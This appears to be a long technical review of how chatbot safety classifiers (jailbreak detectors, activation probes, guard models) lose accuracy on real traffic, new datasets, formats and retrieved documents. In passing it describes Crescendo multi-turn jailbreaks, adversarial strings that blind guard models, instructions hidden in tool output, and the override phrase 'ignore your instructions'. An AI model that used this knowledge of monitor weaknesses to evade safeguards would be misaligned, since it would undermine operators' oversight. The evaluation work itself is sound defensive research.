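Recall was the same in both rows because the attacks and the threshold were the same. The published F1 implies a recall of about 98%, so on WildChat the detector flagged about 98% of attacks and 91% of everything else. If one conversation in 200 were an attack, 0.54% of its flags would be correct, compared with 0.50% for random flagging.

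Resetting the threshold on real chats corrects the false-positive rate, but the detector then misses most attacks. At a false-positive rate of 10% on WildChat, recall falls from 98% to 40%. Sheta and colleagues raised AUROC to 0.810 and recall to 51% at the same false-positive rate by scoring each user message separately. Scoring all the user messages together gave the lowest AUROC of these settings, 0.738. They suggest that harmless messages dilute the signal from the harmful one. This is some evidence against detectors that read whole conversations, but the order reversed on a second model, Qwen2.5 7B, where scoring everything together did best.

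The two harmless sets differ in length as well as realism. Most of the synthetic conversations had only two user messages, while Sheta and colleagues matched the WildChat sample to the length of the attacks. Because the detector's highest score in a conversation is the one that counts, a longer conversation has more chances to be flagged, and length alone could explain some of the 82-point rise in false positives. WildChat also contains real attempts to get past a chatbot's safeguards, which the test counts as harmless, but these are unlikely to explain more than a small part of the 91% flag rate.

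WildChat's users used a general chatbot for all kinds of requests, including role-play and emotionally intense conversations, whereas a bank's customers mostly ask about their accounts. Their messages could be closer to Gemini's polite chats, in which case the synthetic threshold would cause fewer errors. They could also be angry, or full of words such as "fraud" and "stolen" that a cooking conversation would rarely contain. The operator has to run the detector on its own traffic to find out.

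The benchmark in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) includes harmless synthetic conversations that grow more complex, change topic and run long, as attacks do. The paper's stated reason is that natural safe conversations rarely have the structure of an attack. Gemini's chats about hobbies had neither that structure nor the messiness of real users' messages, so they were a poor choice for setting a threshold. A better set would combine harmless synthetic chats that resemble attacks with whatever real messages the operator already has, for example from email or telephone support.

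### Other attacks and other models

The gradient detector's performance also depended on the kind of attack. Sheta and colleagues tested it on 149 successful attacks from Crescendo, an automated method that begins with neutral questions and narrows the subject step by step. Against the same WildChat chats, AUROC fell to 0.50 when the detector scored one message at a time and to 0.31 when it scored three, which means that with three messages it usually rated the attacks as safer than ordinary conversations. In a Crescendo attack, the harmful content tends to appear first in the chatbot's reply, and this detector reads only the user's messages.

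Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) scored about 0.45 on the human-written attacks when it also saw only the user's messages. Sheta and colleagues don't take this as a general weakness, since Meta designed the model to classify replies as well as prompts. Both results give operators a reason to check the chatbot's replies too, although that check can only catch harmful text after the chatbot has written it.

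Changing the chatbot's underlying model hurt the detector as much as switching from synthetic to human conversations. With Qwen2.5 7B in place of Llama, and a new reference direction computed for it, the detector's best AUROC on the human-written attacks was 0.59. The threshold set using Llama and the synthetic chats flagged between 39% and 83% of WildChat, depending on how many messages the detector scored at once.

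CRA-Net's threshold was unreliable too, but the errors went in both directions. Mishra and colleagues set it to catch 90% of synthetic attacks, but in the outside test it caught only 20.7% of the CoSafe attacks and flagged 1.8% of the harmless chats (4 of 222). In a separate test on 1,000 harmless ShareGPT chats of varying length, a threshold chosen by the same rule flagged 80%. All 1,000 were flagged when the test was repeated with a version of CRA-Net whose training discouraged it from learning attack types. Raising that version's threshold from 0.476 to 0.492 cut the false-positive rate from 100% to zero, so nearly all the harmless chats must have had scores within that narrow range. A small change in the traffic could push those scores back above the threshold.

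### Probes that read the chatbot's own activations

A language model turns each text into long lists of numbers, called activations, as it produces a reply. A probe is a very small classifier that takes these activations as input. Because the model already computes them, the probe adds almost no computation.

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes on synthetic data to recognise high-stakes conversations, such as requests for medical or investment advice, where the model's output could lead to serious harm. These conversations are usually not attacks, but the probes face the same problem of transferring from synthetic to human conversations. A company might use such a probe to decide which customers should talk to a person.

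GPT-4o first wrote pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, in the same field and with the same kind of people. It then wrote a message for each situation, varying the language, length and tone. In one pair, residents ask how to collect evidence of illegal dumping by a chemical plant, and a teacher asks how to revive interest in a school composting project. McKenzie and colleagues removed ambiguous messages and those dominated by telltale words, which left about 8,000. They trained the probes on activations from Llama 3.3 70B.

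The six test sets were unlike this training data. They included medical transcripts, doctor–patient dialogues, social media posts about mental health, and prompts in which people tried to provoke harmful replies. Five came from people, and the sixth was a synthetic collection of conversations with tool-using agents. Three contained conversations with several turns, while every training example was a single message.

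Average AUROC fell from over 0.99 on held-out synthetic messages to 0.916 on the six outside datasets. A prompted Llama 3.3 70B, which was not trained on the synthetic data, scored 0.929. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, and the best prompted or fine-tuned language model caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither the probes nor most of the language models could work alone where a false alarm directly affects a user.

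The test may overstate how well all of these classifiers perform, because GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, and McKenzie and colleagues removed the test cases it had labelled ambiguous. When they labelled samples themselves, their labels matched GPT-4o's on 87% of them and each other's on 78%, so the labels are reasonable. But a live system would also have to handle the cases they removed.

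Judging by some of its errors, the probe had learned to rely partly on individual words in the synthetic text. It flagged a message from someone who had gone through emergency exit doors to collect a food delivery, and stopped flagging it when the word "emergency" was removed. Even after the filtering, a simple program that looked only at which words appeared could label 88.9% of the training data correctly. The probe did much better than such a program on the outside sets, so it had learned more than vocabulary.

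Other errors occurred because the stakes of a request depended on the setting. Asking for a share price is usually trivial, but it can be high-stakes when an agent supplies the figure to traders at a financial company. McKenzie and colleagues found many misses of this kind among the conversations with tool-using agents. This is a concept shift because the correct label depends on the business, and a probe trained on general messages cannot learn that dependence.

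*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini (2026)* also reports that probes perform worse when the input shifts to long texts or multi-turn conversations. An operator who trains a probe on single synthetic messages because they are cheaper to generate should expect this problem once customers reply.

### Examples from the target domain

McKenzie and colleagues improved the high-stakes probes by continuing to train them on labelled samples from the four outside datasets that had separate development data. As few as 32 samples, half of them high-stakes, raised average AUROC, and with more samples the probes outperformed the prompted Llama 3.3 70B. Even with 256 samples, probes trained first on the synthetic data did better than probes trained only on the new samples. McKenzie and colleagues don't report how much the added samples improved recall at a 1% false-positive rate.

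Better instructions for the generator can replace some of the labels. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) repeated the high-stakes experiment on the same four sets with probes on Gemma 3 27B. Four language models each wrote 600 examples under each of two prompts, and the probes trained on up to 590 of them. One prompt only defined "high-stakes", and the other also described the kinds of conversation in the test sets.

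| Training data | Average AUROC on the four sets |
|---|---|
| Synthetic, from a definition only | 0.84–0.90 |
| Synthetic, with a description of the target conversations | 0.93–0.95 |
| Labelled examples from the target sets | 0.98 |

The description closed about half of the gap between generic synthetic data and real examples. An operator can often write one before launch. For example, a bank knows that its customers will ask about blocked cards and disputed payments. However, Checkervarty wrote the description knowing fully how the test sets were built, and few operators know their future traffic so well. Checkervarty also used labelled data from the same sources to decide when to stop training, so all the synthetic probes were partly informed by the target domain.

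The description helped less with other tasks, and it made almost no difference for probes that detect harmful replies. It raised AUROC with all four generators for probes that check whether a reply follows the user's instruction, but the results still ranged from 0.71 to 0.93. Most of these instruction probes were still improving well beyond 170 examples, while high-stakes probes were close to their best score with 80.

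Checkervarty attributed the difference to how well each probe generalized from one kind of example to another. When trained on one kind of synthetic conversation and tested on the others, a high-stakes probe had an AUROC of 0.98 and an instruction probe had 0.80. Many of a company's rules for its chatbot are instructions, so a probe for them would probably need training examples of each way a rule can be broken. An operator can run the same test on its own synthetic data before it has any users.

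### Ranking well and having a usable threshold

CRA-Net and the high-stakes probes have almost the same AUROC on outside data, 0.919 and 0.916. But the best probe caught 43% of its targets at a 1% false-positive rate, while CRA-Net, at its synthetic-data threshold, caught 21% at nearly twice that false-positive rate. The test sets differ, so these results don't establish that the probe is better. They do illustrate that AUROC is a poor guide to performance at the thresholds an operator could use, because thresholds that flag half of all harmless conversations can contribute to a high score.

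The table applies the published error rates to 10,000 conversations, of which 50 are of the kind the detector is looking for.

| Detector and threshold | AUROC | Targets caught, of 50 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient detector, synthetic threshold | 0.761 | 49 | 9,040 |
| Gradient detector, reset to 10% false positives | 0.761 | 20 | 995 |
| CRA-Net, synthetic threshold | 0.919 | 10 | 179 |
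| CRA-Net, reset to 90% recall | 0.919 | 45 | 1,612 |
| Best high-stakes probe, reset to 1% false positives | about 0.92 | 22 | 100 |

None of these would be acceptable as a filter that blocks customers. The last row could work as a first stage, with a slower, more accurate model checking the 122 flagged conversations. McKenzie and colleagues suggest accepting even more false positives at the first stage, 20% to 40%, because the probe then catches many more of its targets and a false alarm uses only some extra computation.

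Mishra and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold on real harmless chats and then measuring recall on synthetic attacks. Measured this way, the better version of CRA-Net caught every synthetic attack with no false alarms on ShareGPT. But the same kind of detector had to flag 15.3% of harmless chats to catch 90% of the CoSafe attacks. An operator who followed the recommendation would know how many customers the detector would interrupt, but would greatly overestimate how many attacks it would stop.

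## Tests on unseen datasets, domains and formats

A classifier may do badly on one outside dataset because that dataset is unusually hard. Leave-one-dataset-out testing gives a steadier estimate. The tester trains the classifier on all but one of many datasets, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this until each dataset has been left out once. The test of false-success detectors on an unseen airline and an unseen retailer used the same design, but with only two businesses.

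### Near-perfect scores on familiar datasets

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Max Fomin of the security company Zenity ran this test on detectors of malicious prompts. The test used 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets, and 47% of the prompts were malicious. These included requests for harmful content, attempts to get past a model's safeguards or extract a secret password, and instructions hidden in an email or a tool's output. The harmless prompts included company emails and everyday questions. The detectors were probes, in this case logistic regressions on a language model's activations at the end of the prompt.

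For comparison, Fomin ran ordinary cross-validation, which shuffles all the prompts together, splits them into five parts, and tests on each part after training on the other four. Every dataset then supplies both training and test examples.

| Language model supplying the activations | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, unseen datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
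| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The gap is 8.0 to 16.5 points. *False Sense of Security* (2025) similarly reports that probes with over 98% accuracy on familiar data lost 15 to 99 points on other datasets.

Cross-validation did not predict which datasets the probes would classify poorly. The Llama probe detected 91% of the harmful requests in one unseen dataset and 43% in another. It detected 98.9% of the instructions hidden in tool output, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model detected none. The Llama probe also flagged 17% of the company emails when it was trained without that dataset.

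The pooled AUROC of 0.912 is computed from the scores of 17 classifiers, one for each dataset left out (Fomin merged two similar ones), and those scores may not be on the same scale. A harmless email scored by one classifier can outrank an attack scored by another, even if each classifier ranks prompts well within the dataset it was tested on. Some classifiers also ranked prompts poorly within a single dataset. AUROC ranged from 0.655 to 0.994 across the six datasets that contain both malicious and harmless prompts.

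An operator that uses one threshold for all its traffic faces both problems. Choosing a new threshold for each test set can hide the first problem in a published evaluation. Goehausen and Sousa (2026) criticise this practice in *Gate AI* and used a single threshold for all 16 benchmarks in their own evaluation.

### Learning the dataset instead of the attack

Six of the datasets in *When Benchmarks Lie* contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. A classifier can label prompts from these eleven datasets correctly by recognising their source, without having learned anything about attacks. Fomin trained a separate classifier to identify each prompt's dataset from the activations that the Llama probe used, and it was right 89% of the time, compared with about 6% for random guessing.

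In an invented example of how this could happen, a shop wants a prompt-injection filter. It has 2,000 harmless messages from real customers, half from its website and half from its app, and 1,000 attacks written by a language model. The language model ends 98% of its messages with a full stop, but customers end only 10% of theirs with one.

A filter that flags every message ending in a full stop would correctly classify 980 attacks and 1,800 harmless messages, or 93% of the total, and cross-validation would give the same figure. The shop's staff then type 1,000 attacks of their own and end 120 of them with a full stop. The filter catches only those 120, so its recall is 12%, barely above its false-positive rate of 10%.

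Before its staff wrote their attacks, the shop could not have found this by leaving out datasets, because it had only one source of attacks and would have had none left to train on. An operator therefore needs at least two independent sources for each class, and two language models given the same prompt may not be independent enough.

To look for shortcuts like the full stop, Fomin passed the activations through a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that rewrites them as a long list of features, nearly all of them zero for any one prompt, and many features correspond to a recognisable topic or style. Fomin retrained the logistic regression without each dataset *i* in turn and defined the retention of a feature *j* as the smallest fraction of its weight, *w_j*, that survived:

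*r_j* = min over *i* of (*w_j* without dataset *i*) / (*w_j* with all datasets)

A retention near 1 means the feature's weight does not depend on any one dataset. Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was 0.5 or less. A negative value means the feature switched from being evidence of an attack to being evidence of a harmless prompt, or the reverse.

Once the shop has both sets of attacks, it can do the same calculation for the full stop. In a plain logistic regression with a single yes-or-no feature, the feature's weight is the logarithm of the odds ratio.

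| Training data | Attacks with and without a full stop | Harmless messages with and without | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four sources | 1,100 and 900 | 200 and 1,800 | ln 11 = 2.40 |
| No attacks from the language model | 120 and 880 | 200 and 1,800 | ln 1.23 = 0.20 |
| No attacks from staff | 980 and 20 | 200 and 1,800 | ln 441 = 6.09 |
| No website messages (or no app messages) | 1,100 and 900 | 100 and 900 | ln 11 = 2.40 |

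The smallest weight is 0.20, which gives a retention below 0.1. The full stop counts as evidence of an attack almost entirely because of one dataset.

Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 were shortcuts on Llama (28%) and 22 on Gemma (44%). These shares depend heavily on the cut-off. On Llama, the share rises from 14% at a cut-off of 0.3 to 56% at 0.7. Six of the 14 Llama shortcuts were clearly more common in malicious prompts, so a developer who checked only whether a feature separates the two classes would have kept them.

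The evidence that these shortcuts cause the gap is weak, and Fomin does not claim that they do. Removing all 14 changed AUROC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carry the same information. Single-class datasets cannot explain the whole gap, because it still averaged 12.5 points on five datasets with a reasonable mix of both classes, where a prompt's source does not reveal its label. Even with mixed classes, a classifier can learn what attacks look like in a particular dataset. Part of the gap may also be concept shift, since datasets can define an attack differently.

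### Seven remedies that did little

Fomin tried seven standard ways to make a classifier depend less on its training datasets, the first six with Llama and the last with Gemma.

| Remedy | Change on unseen datasets, in points |
|---|---|
| Penalise activations that reveal the dataset to a second classifier | +0.4 |
| Delete the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
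| Give small datasets as much weight as large ones | −1.0 |
| The same, with a milder correction | −0.5 |
| Give each type of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and harmless prompts | 0.0 |
| Set the 22 shortcut features to zero | +0.7 |

The second remedy, deleting the directions that identify datasets, failed. It raised accuracy on one set of email attacks by 21 points but lowered it on the tool-output attacks by 34, while deleting 16 random directions made almost no difference. The directions that identify datasets must therefore also carry information about attacks. In the shop's data, for example, "ignore your instructions" might appear only in the attacks from the language model. A method that deletes everything specific to one source would delete this phrase, even though it is real evidence of an attack.

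Fomin tuned these remedies only moderately, so one of them might work with more tuning. Training on a similar dataset did help in one case. Accuracy on harmful requests averaged 71% when one of the two harmful-request datasets was left out of training, and 45% when both were.

A prompted model avoids dataset shortcuts of this kind because it isn't trained on the datasets, but its results depend on the prompt. Fomin tested Llama-3.1-8B with four prompts for detecting hidden instructions. Recall ranged from 11% to 93%, and the false-positive rate from 0.5% to 18.9%. The prompt with the highest recall assigned the model the role of a security analyst. With that prompt, the model flagged 91% of the harmless emails in one dataset.

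### Newly written prompts

Operators who use an existing guard model usually don't know what its developer trained it on, so they can't choose a public dataset that they know is new to the model. They can test it on prompts they write themselves instead. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate model on the public prompts, had 91.0% accuracy on those and 33.8% on the new ones.

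About 62% of the public prompts are harmful, compared with 93% of the new ones, so accuracy on the new set depends more on recall and less on the false-positive rate. The recall figures below are estimates from Young's published results. They assume that each model was as accurate on the ten new harmless prompts as on harmless prompts overall.

| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Recall, public | Recall, new |
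|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 85% | 38% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 83% | 44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 49% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |

Llama Guard's 26-point drop in accuracy nearly disappears when only harmful prompts are counted. It missed most of them in both sets, but the 500 harmless prompts in the public set raised its accuracy there. Young singles out Granite Guardian 3.2 for having the smallest gap between the two sets and suggests that it may suit operators who expect new attacks. But a small gap doesn't show that a classifier works well, since one that flagged prompts at random would have no gap. Granite Guardian caught only half of the harmful prompts and flagged a third of the harmless ones.

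The drops for the top three models are real, and Young offers two explanations. The models may have overfitted to the style of public benchmarks, or their training data may have included the test prompts. Young acknowledges that the results cannot prove the second explanation.

Some of the new prompts also test something different, because they would matter to a shop but fit no usual category of harm. In one, a customer asks for a refund after the 30-day limit because a grandmother has died, and in another, the user tells the chatbot to ignore the return policy on a purchase made eight months ago. Young's examples of borderline prompts include a question about which household chemicals should never be mixed, and the published error rates imply that the correct answer to nearly all borderline prompts was "refuse". A guard model that labels these messages safe may be applying its own definition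 correctly. Other new prompts are harder versions of familiar attacks, such as a request, supposedly from a security team, for ways around two-step login.

Qwen3Guard's results on other tests are evidence against memorisation as the main cause. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which promotes a rival guard, reports that Qwen3Guard-8B beat Llama Guard 3 and 4 on every detection score in its main comparison. Training-data overlap with public benchmarks could have helped it there. Such overlap is less likely to have helped on DynaBench, the benchmark of business rules. *UniGuard* reports an F1 of 70.4% on DynaBench for the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard, close to the scores of models trained specifically for such rules. Qwen3Guard can evidently judge unfamiliar rules when given them in writing.

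Most of the drop probably comes from Young's prompts being subtler and following a different definition, with an unknown amount coming from overfitting. To measure the overfitting, someone could write new prompts as blunt as the public ones and compare results on the two sets.

A claim of memorisation in *GuardNet* (2026) has a similar weakness. A ProtectAI detector had a perfect F1 on a test that overlapped with public data and an F1 of zero on unseen harmful requests. But ProtectAI built the detector to detect prompt injection, so the second test mostly measured a task it was not designed for. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, the same detector caught every attempt to extract a password and 74% of attempts to get past safeguards, but no plain requests for harmful content.

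Young also found that two guard models sometimes answered the message instead of classifying it, a failure that an accuracy score does not describe. This happened in 13.6% of cases for one model and 11.1% for the other. In one test, the user proposed a role-play about a VIP customer with unlimited returns, and NVIDIA's guard model produced a shop assistant's reply requesting the order number. Operators should therefore check how their software handles output that is neither "safe" nor "unsafe", because treating it as "safe" would let the message through.

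### One guard model in several industries

In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared 19 guard models across eight fields, including finance, law, education and social media. They collected more than 150 policy documents, such as financial regulators' reports and social networks' rules, and extracted over 1,000 rules from them with GPT-4o's help. They had language models with weak safety training write messages that break each rule, then had each message rewritten as a harmless one on the same topic.

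The table gives recall first and the false-positive rate second. The false-positive rates are approximate, calculated from the published F1 and recall by assuming that half the messages are harmless. The benchmark has no customer-service section, so the table includes a human resources column, which covers the staff rules of consumer companies such as Amazon and Apple.

| Guard model | Messaging apps | Human resources | Finance | Law |
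|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3B | 82%, 48% | 87%, 35% | 86%, 4% | 74%, 11% |
| WildGuard | 85%, 39% | 67%, 20% | 77%, 1% | 64%, 3% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 55%, 22% | 28%, 10% | 61%, 47% | 66%, 67% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 44%, 45% | 45%, 46% | 45%, 46% | 47%, 48% |

Granite Guardian has about the same recall in finance and messaging, but it flags roughly twelve times as many harmless messages in messaging as in finance. On these results, it would be a reasonable choice for a bank but not for a messaging company. In law, Llama Guard 4 flags harmless and violating messages equally often. Microsoft's Azure Content Safety, which is not in the table, caught 13% of violations in messaging and none in finance.

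Kang and colleagues graded every guard model against each field's rules, regardless of which categories its developer meant it to cover, so the differences between fields do not show that an industry's vocabulary is the problem. Low recall in finance, for example, may mean that the model has no category for insider trading. The harmless messages also deliberately resemble violations, so a model with a 48% false-positive rate on them would probably have a much lower rate on ordinary chat. Results carried over between related settings, such as messaging apps and online communities, so an operator can learn something from a test in a similar business, but little from an average over eight fields.

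Kang and colleagues also conclude that larger guard models are not always better, partly because Llama Guard 3 1B has a higher average F1 than the 8B version. But in their table, the 1B model flags harmless messages as often as violations. On a balanced test, flagging half of all messages at random gives an F1 of 0.5, and this model's average was 0.485.

Performance also depended on the format of the input. For code, 12 of 14 guard models did better on conversations than on single statements or requests, and for cybersecurity 13 of 14 did. When Kang and colleagues appended strings designed to mislead a guard model, the 5-billion-parameter Granite Guardian missed 93% of the violations it had previously caught, compared with 20% for WildGuard.

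### Retrieved documents in the input

Adding harmless text can also change a guard model's verdict. Many customer-service chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents, such as help pages, and adds them to the customer's question before the chatbot answers. If the guard model receives the combined text, its input differs considerably from the short messages it was probably trained on.

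In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) added five Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful questions and measured how often the verdicts of three Llama Guard versions and two gpt-oss models changed. This share of changed verdicts, called the flip rate, can be measured without labels.

Across the five models, an average of 10.9% of verdicts on questions flipped, ranging from 3% to 24%. Of these flips, 72% turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. Llama Guard 4 did worst. It flipped 24% of its verdicts and 90% of those flips were errors, so it missed about 19 more harmful questions in every 100. When the models judged chatbots' replies, 8.4% of verdicts flipped. She et al. checked 150 of those flips by hand and judged 64% to be errors.

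Adding a single passage was enough to cause many of the flips, and adding more passages caused few others. Randomly chosen passages also caused flips, so the passages' subject is probably not the main cause.

On 1,569 harmless questions, about 14% of verdicts flipped, but here two thirds of the flips corrected a wrong verdict. The passages seem to push verdicts towards "safe", which reduces false alarms on harmless questions and causes misses on harmful ones. This resembles a threshold shift, so an operator whose guard model returns a score could try a new threshold for inputs with documents. That would fix only part of the problem, because a sizeable minority of flips went the other way.

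She and her colleagues tried two other fixes. Having gpt-oss-120b reason for longer lowered its flip rate by only about 0.5 points on questions and 1.5 points on replies. Telling the five guard models to ignore the documents lowered the flip rate for three of them on questions and for all of them on replies. But for four of the models, it also increased the proportion of flips on questions that were errors.

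A simpler solution for the customer's question is to run the guard model before the software adds any documents. The guard model can also check a reply without the documents if the rule concerns only the reply's content. But a rule such as "never promise a refund that the help page does not allow" can't be applied without the help page. An operator with such rules should measure the flip rate on its own help pages, which may affect verdicts differently from Wikipedia.

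### Training on several versions of the same case

In *UniGuard*, Pham, Vu and colleagues try to prevent format problems during training. They took 1,000 cases from public safety datasets. Each case had a user's prompt, and about half also had a reply. A language model turned each case into a longer conversation, records of a single agent using tools, and records of several agents working together. This produced 8,482 training examples, which they used to fine-tune the smallest Qwen3Guard model, with 0.6 billion parameters.

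The training loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, has three parts:

total loss = classification loss + 0.3 × contrastive loss + calibration loss

The classification loss penalises wrong labels, as in ordinary fine-tuning. The contrastive loss pulls together the model's internal representations of different versions of one case if they have the same label, and pushes other cases away. This discourages the model from treating a privacy leak in a chat and the same leak in a tool record as unrelated. The calibration loss compares the model's confidence on one version with the average probability it gives the correct label on the others, and penalises overconfidence twice as heavily as underconfidence.

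The three tests, ATBench, PolicyGuardBench and DynaBench, used formats absent from the training data. ATBench contains long records of agents using tools, laid out differently from those in training. PolicyGuardBench adds a written policy to such records. The table gives F1 for violations.

| Model | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B, before this training | 9.8% | 4.3% | 56.7% |
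| Fine-tuned with the classification loss only | 46.7% | 55.0% | 65.5% |
| UniGuard, all three losses | 66.4% | 64.8% | 74.9% |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 66.5% | 81.8% | 76.9% |

UniGuard gained 45 points on average. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples accounts for 32 of them, so most of the benefit came from training on more formats. An operator could get that part of the gain with standard training software. Average F1 over eight tests on the original formats fell by only 0.35 points.

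F1 may overstate the results on agent records. If half the items in a test are violations, a program that always answers "unsafe" has an F1 of 67%, slightly above UniGuard's scores on ATBench and PolicyGuardBench. The starting model's very low F1 means it rarely flagged a violation correctly, so some of the improvement could come from flagging more items, whether or not they are violations. Recall and false-positive rates would settle this, but Pham and colleagues do not report them for these tests.

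The calibration loss had little effect on F1 but made the model's confidence scores more useful. Pham and colleagues set a confidence threshold at which the model would classify at least 80% of cases in the development data itself and pass the rest to a person or a stronger model. In the three new formats, UniGuard classified 73% to 78% of cases itself with the calibration loss, compared with 34% to 42% without it.

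Pham and colleagues present the method as a way to handle new formats, not new subjects or rules. When they added training examples based on policies from PolicyGuardBench's training set, F1 rose from 64.8% to 70.3% on that benchmark and by less than half a point on the other two.

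## A self-harm detector moved from social media posts to chatbot text

Most of the classifiers described so far learned from text written by a language model and then had to judge text written by people. Zhang and Ren (2025) describe the reverse in *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails*. They trained a self-harm detector at IBM on Reddit posts, then used it to screen both the prompts and the replies of a general chatbot. They report that false alarms made the detector almost unusable, but their figures suggest that the main problem was that it missed most of the violations.

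### Two forums as training data

The violations in the training data were posts from SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts. The harmless examples came from a forum for teenagers. Zhang and Ren drew 40,000 posts at random, trained on 80% of them and kept 10% for testing. BERT, a small language model, converted each post into numbers, and a small neural network classified the result. On the test posts, the detector had a recall of 96.0% and a false-positive rate of 1.8%.

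That test is easier than it looks, because each post's label came from its forum and nobody judged the posts individually. A detector can score well by telling despair from chat about school and games. It doesn't have to learn to distinguish self-harm from other talk of death or distress, because a teenagers' forum probably contains few harmless posts that could be mistaken for self-harm.

The labels also don't match well with what the detector is meant to find. Zhang and Ren want it to find content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm, but people mostly post on SuicideWatch to express their own distress. A chatbot's reply would instead break the rule by, for example, encouraging a user to harm themselves. ROOST's *Mila's Suicide Prevention Guardrail* describes a filter that reads only chatbots' replies and looks for encouragement and instructions. Moving a detector from forum posts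 to chatbot replies is therefore partly a concept shift.

### Fewer false alarms per message, but many missed violations

Zhang and Ren tested the detector on 20,000 prompts and replies sampled from IBM's internal chatbot logs, and on PR Insights, a set of 6,000 entries that each have a context, a question and an answer. Zhang and Ren describe the answers as a model's responses, but *OneShield* (DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the entries as examples that volunteers submitted for training language models, so people may have written many of them. Five annotators labelled both sources, and Zhang and Ren kept only the items on which all five agreed. This removed the borderline cases, so the detector's error rate could be higher on ordinary traffic.

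| Test set | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | 96.0% | 1.8% | 98.1% |
| PR Insights, contexts | 0% | 0.9% | 0% |
| PR Insights, questions | 12.5% | 0.6% | 2.6% |
| PR Insights, answers | 62.5% | 1.2% | 12.7% |
| Chatbot logs | 36.0% | 0.4% | 30.2% |

The logs are the more reliable of the two, since each part of PR Insights had only about 8 to 16 violations. The published rates for the logs correspond to 89 violations, of which the detector caught 32, and 74 false alarms among 19,911 harmless items. (They also give an F1 of 32.8%, twice the published figure of 16.4%.)

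The false-positive rate was lower on every new test set than on Reddit. Precision fell mainly because violations were rare, at 0.45% of the logs compared with about half of the Reddit posts. If the detector had kept its Reddit error rates on the logs, it would have caught about 85 violations and raised about 350 false alarms, for a precision of 20%. Its actual precision was 30%. From the Reddit test and an estimate of how rare violations would be, an operator could have predicted that most alarms would be false, but not that recall would fall from 96% to 36%.

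The false alarms still matter because they can lead to harmless text being blocked. The detector runs inside OneShield, IBM's collection of filters, where a separate component decides whether to pass a text, mask part of it or block it. If that component blocks every flagged text, it will block about four harmless items in every 1,000, and seven in ten of its blocks will be mistakes. Someone who asks how to support a bereaved friend might get a refusal or a crisis message instead of advice.

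### Rewriting the Reddit posts by machine

Zhang and Ren propose two explanations for the drop: machine-written text differs from human text, and people use a chatbot for far more subjects than the two forums cover. They mention five experiments without numbering them, and the test on new sources appears to be the first.

In the second experiment, Zhang and Ren had a language model paraphrase the Reddit test posts and ran the unchanged detector on the paraphrases. Recall fell from 96.0% to 69.9%, while the false-positive rate rose only from 1.77% to 1.87%. In the third experiment, they checked whether the paraphrases kept the meaning of the originals. Over 98% of the pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.8, which they take as proof that the meanings were the same.

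The two printed pairs make this doubtful. In one, the paraphrase cuts a post of about 100 words to about 40 and omits the writer's statement of feeling alone. Its similarity score is still 0.91. The remaining sentences are nearly identical to the original, so the paraphrase doesn't sound like a chatbot. The detector caught the original but missed the paraphrase, perhaps because some of the evidence had been removed. In the other pair, the paraphrase of a harmless post about hiding one's age online includes a remark about "just disappearing" that isn't in the printed original, and the detector flags the paraphrase.

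The choice of paraphraser also limits the test. Hugging Face's *T5 Paraphrase Paws* describes it as a model for rewording English sentences, so its output has little in common with a chatbot's answer to a question. Using a chatbot to paraphrase would risk refusals instead. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), about 14% to 20% of the examples turned into refusals when a language model paraphrased them.

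### Whether machine-written text is harder in general

Research on hate speech gives a reason to doubt that machine authorship is the main difficulty. *HateBench* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors on 7,838 hand-labelled texts that six language models had written about 34 identity groups. None of the detectors had been trained specifically on machine-written text. All eight had a higher macro F1 on GPT-3.5's text than on human posts, and seven also did on GPT-4's text. OpenAI's moderation model scored 0.91 on GPT-3.5's text, 0.66 on GPT-4's and 0.63 on the human posts. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison and found an even larger gap in favour of machine text for most detectors.

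The human posts came from another dataset with its own labels, so they may have been harder to classify. But the results show that detectors don't always fail on machine text. The drop in accuracy from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was caused by profanity, which Shen and colleagues found in 17% of GPT-3.5's harmless texts and 53% of GPT-4's, often as emphasis in a compliment. The accuracy of Google's Perspective detector on harmless texts fell from 0.82 to 0.46 between the two models. A detector that treats swearing as a sign of hate will also misclassify harmless human text that contains it.

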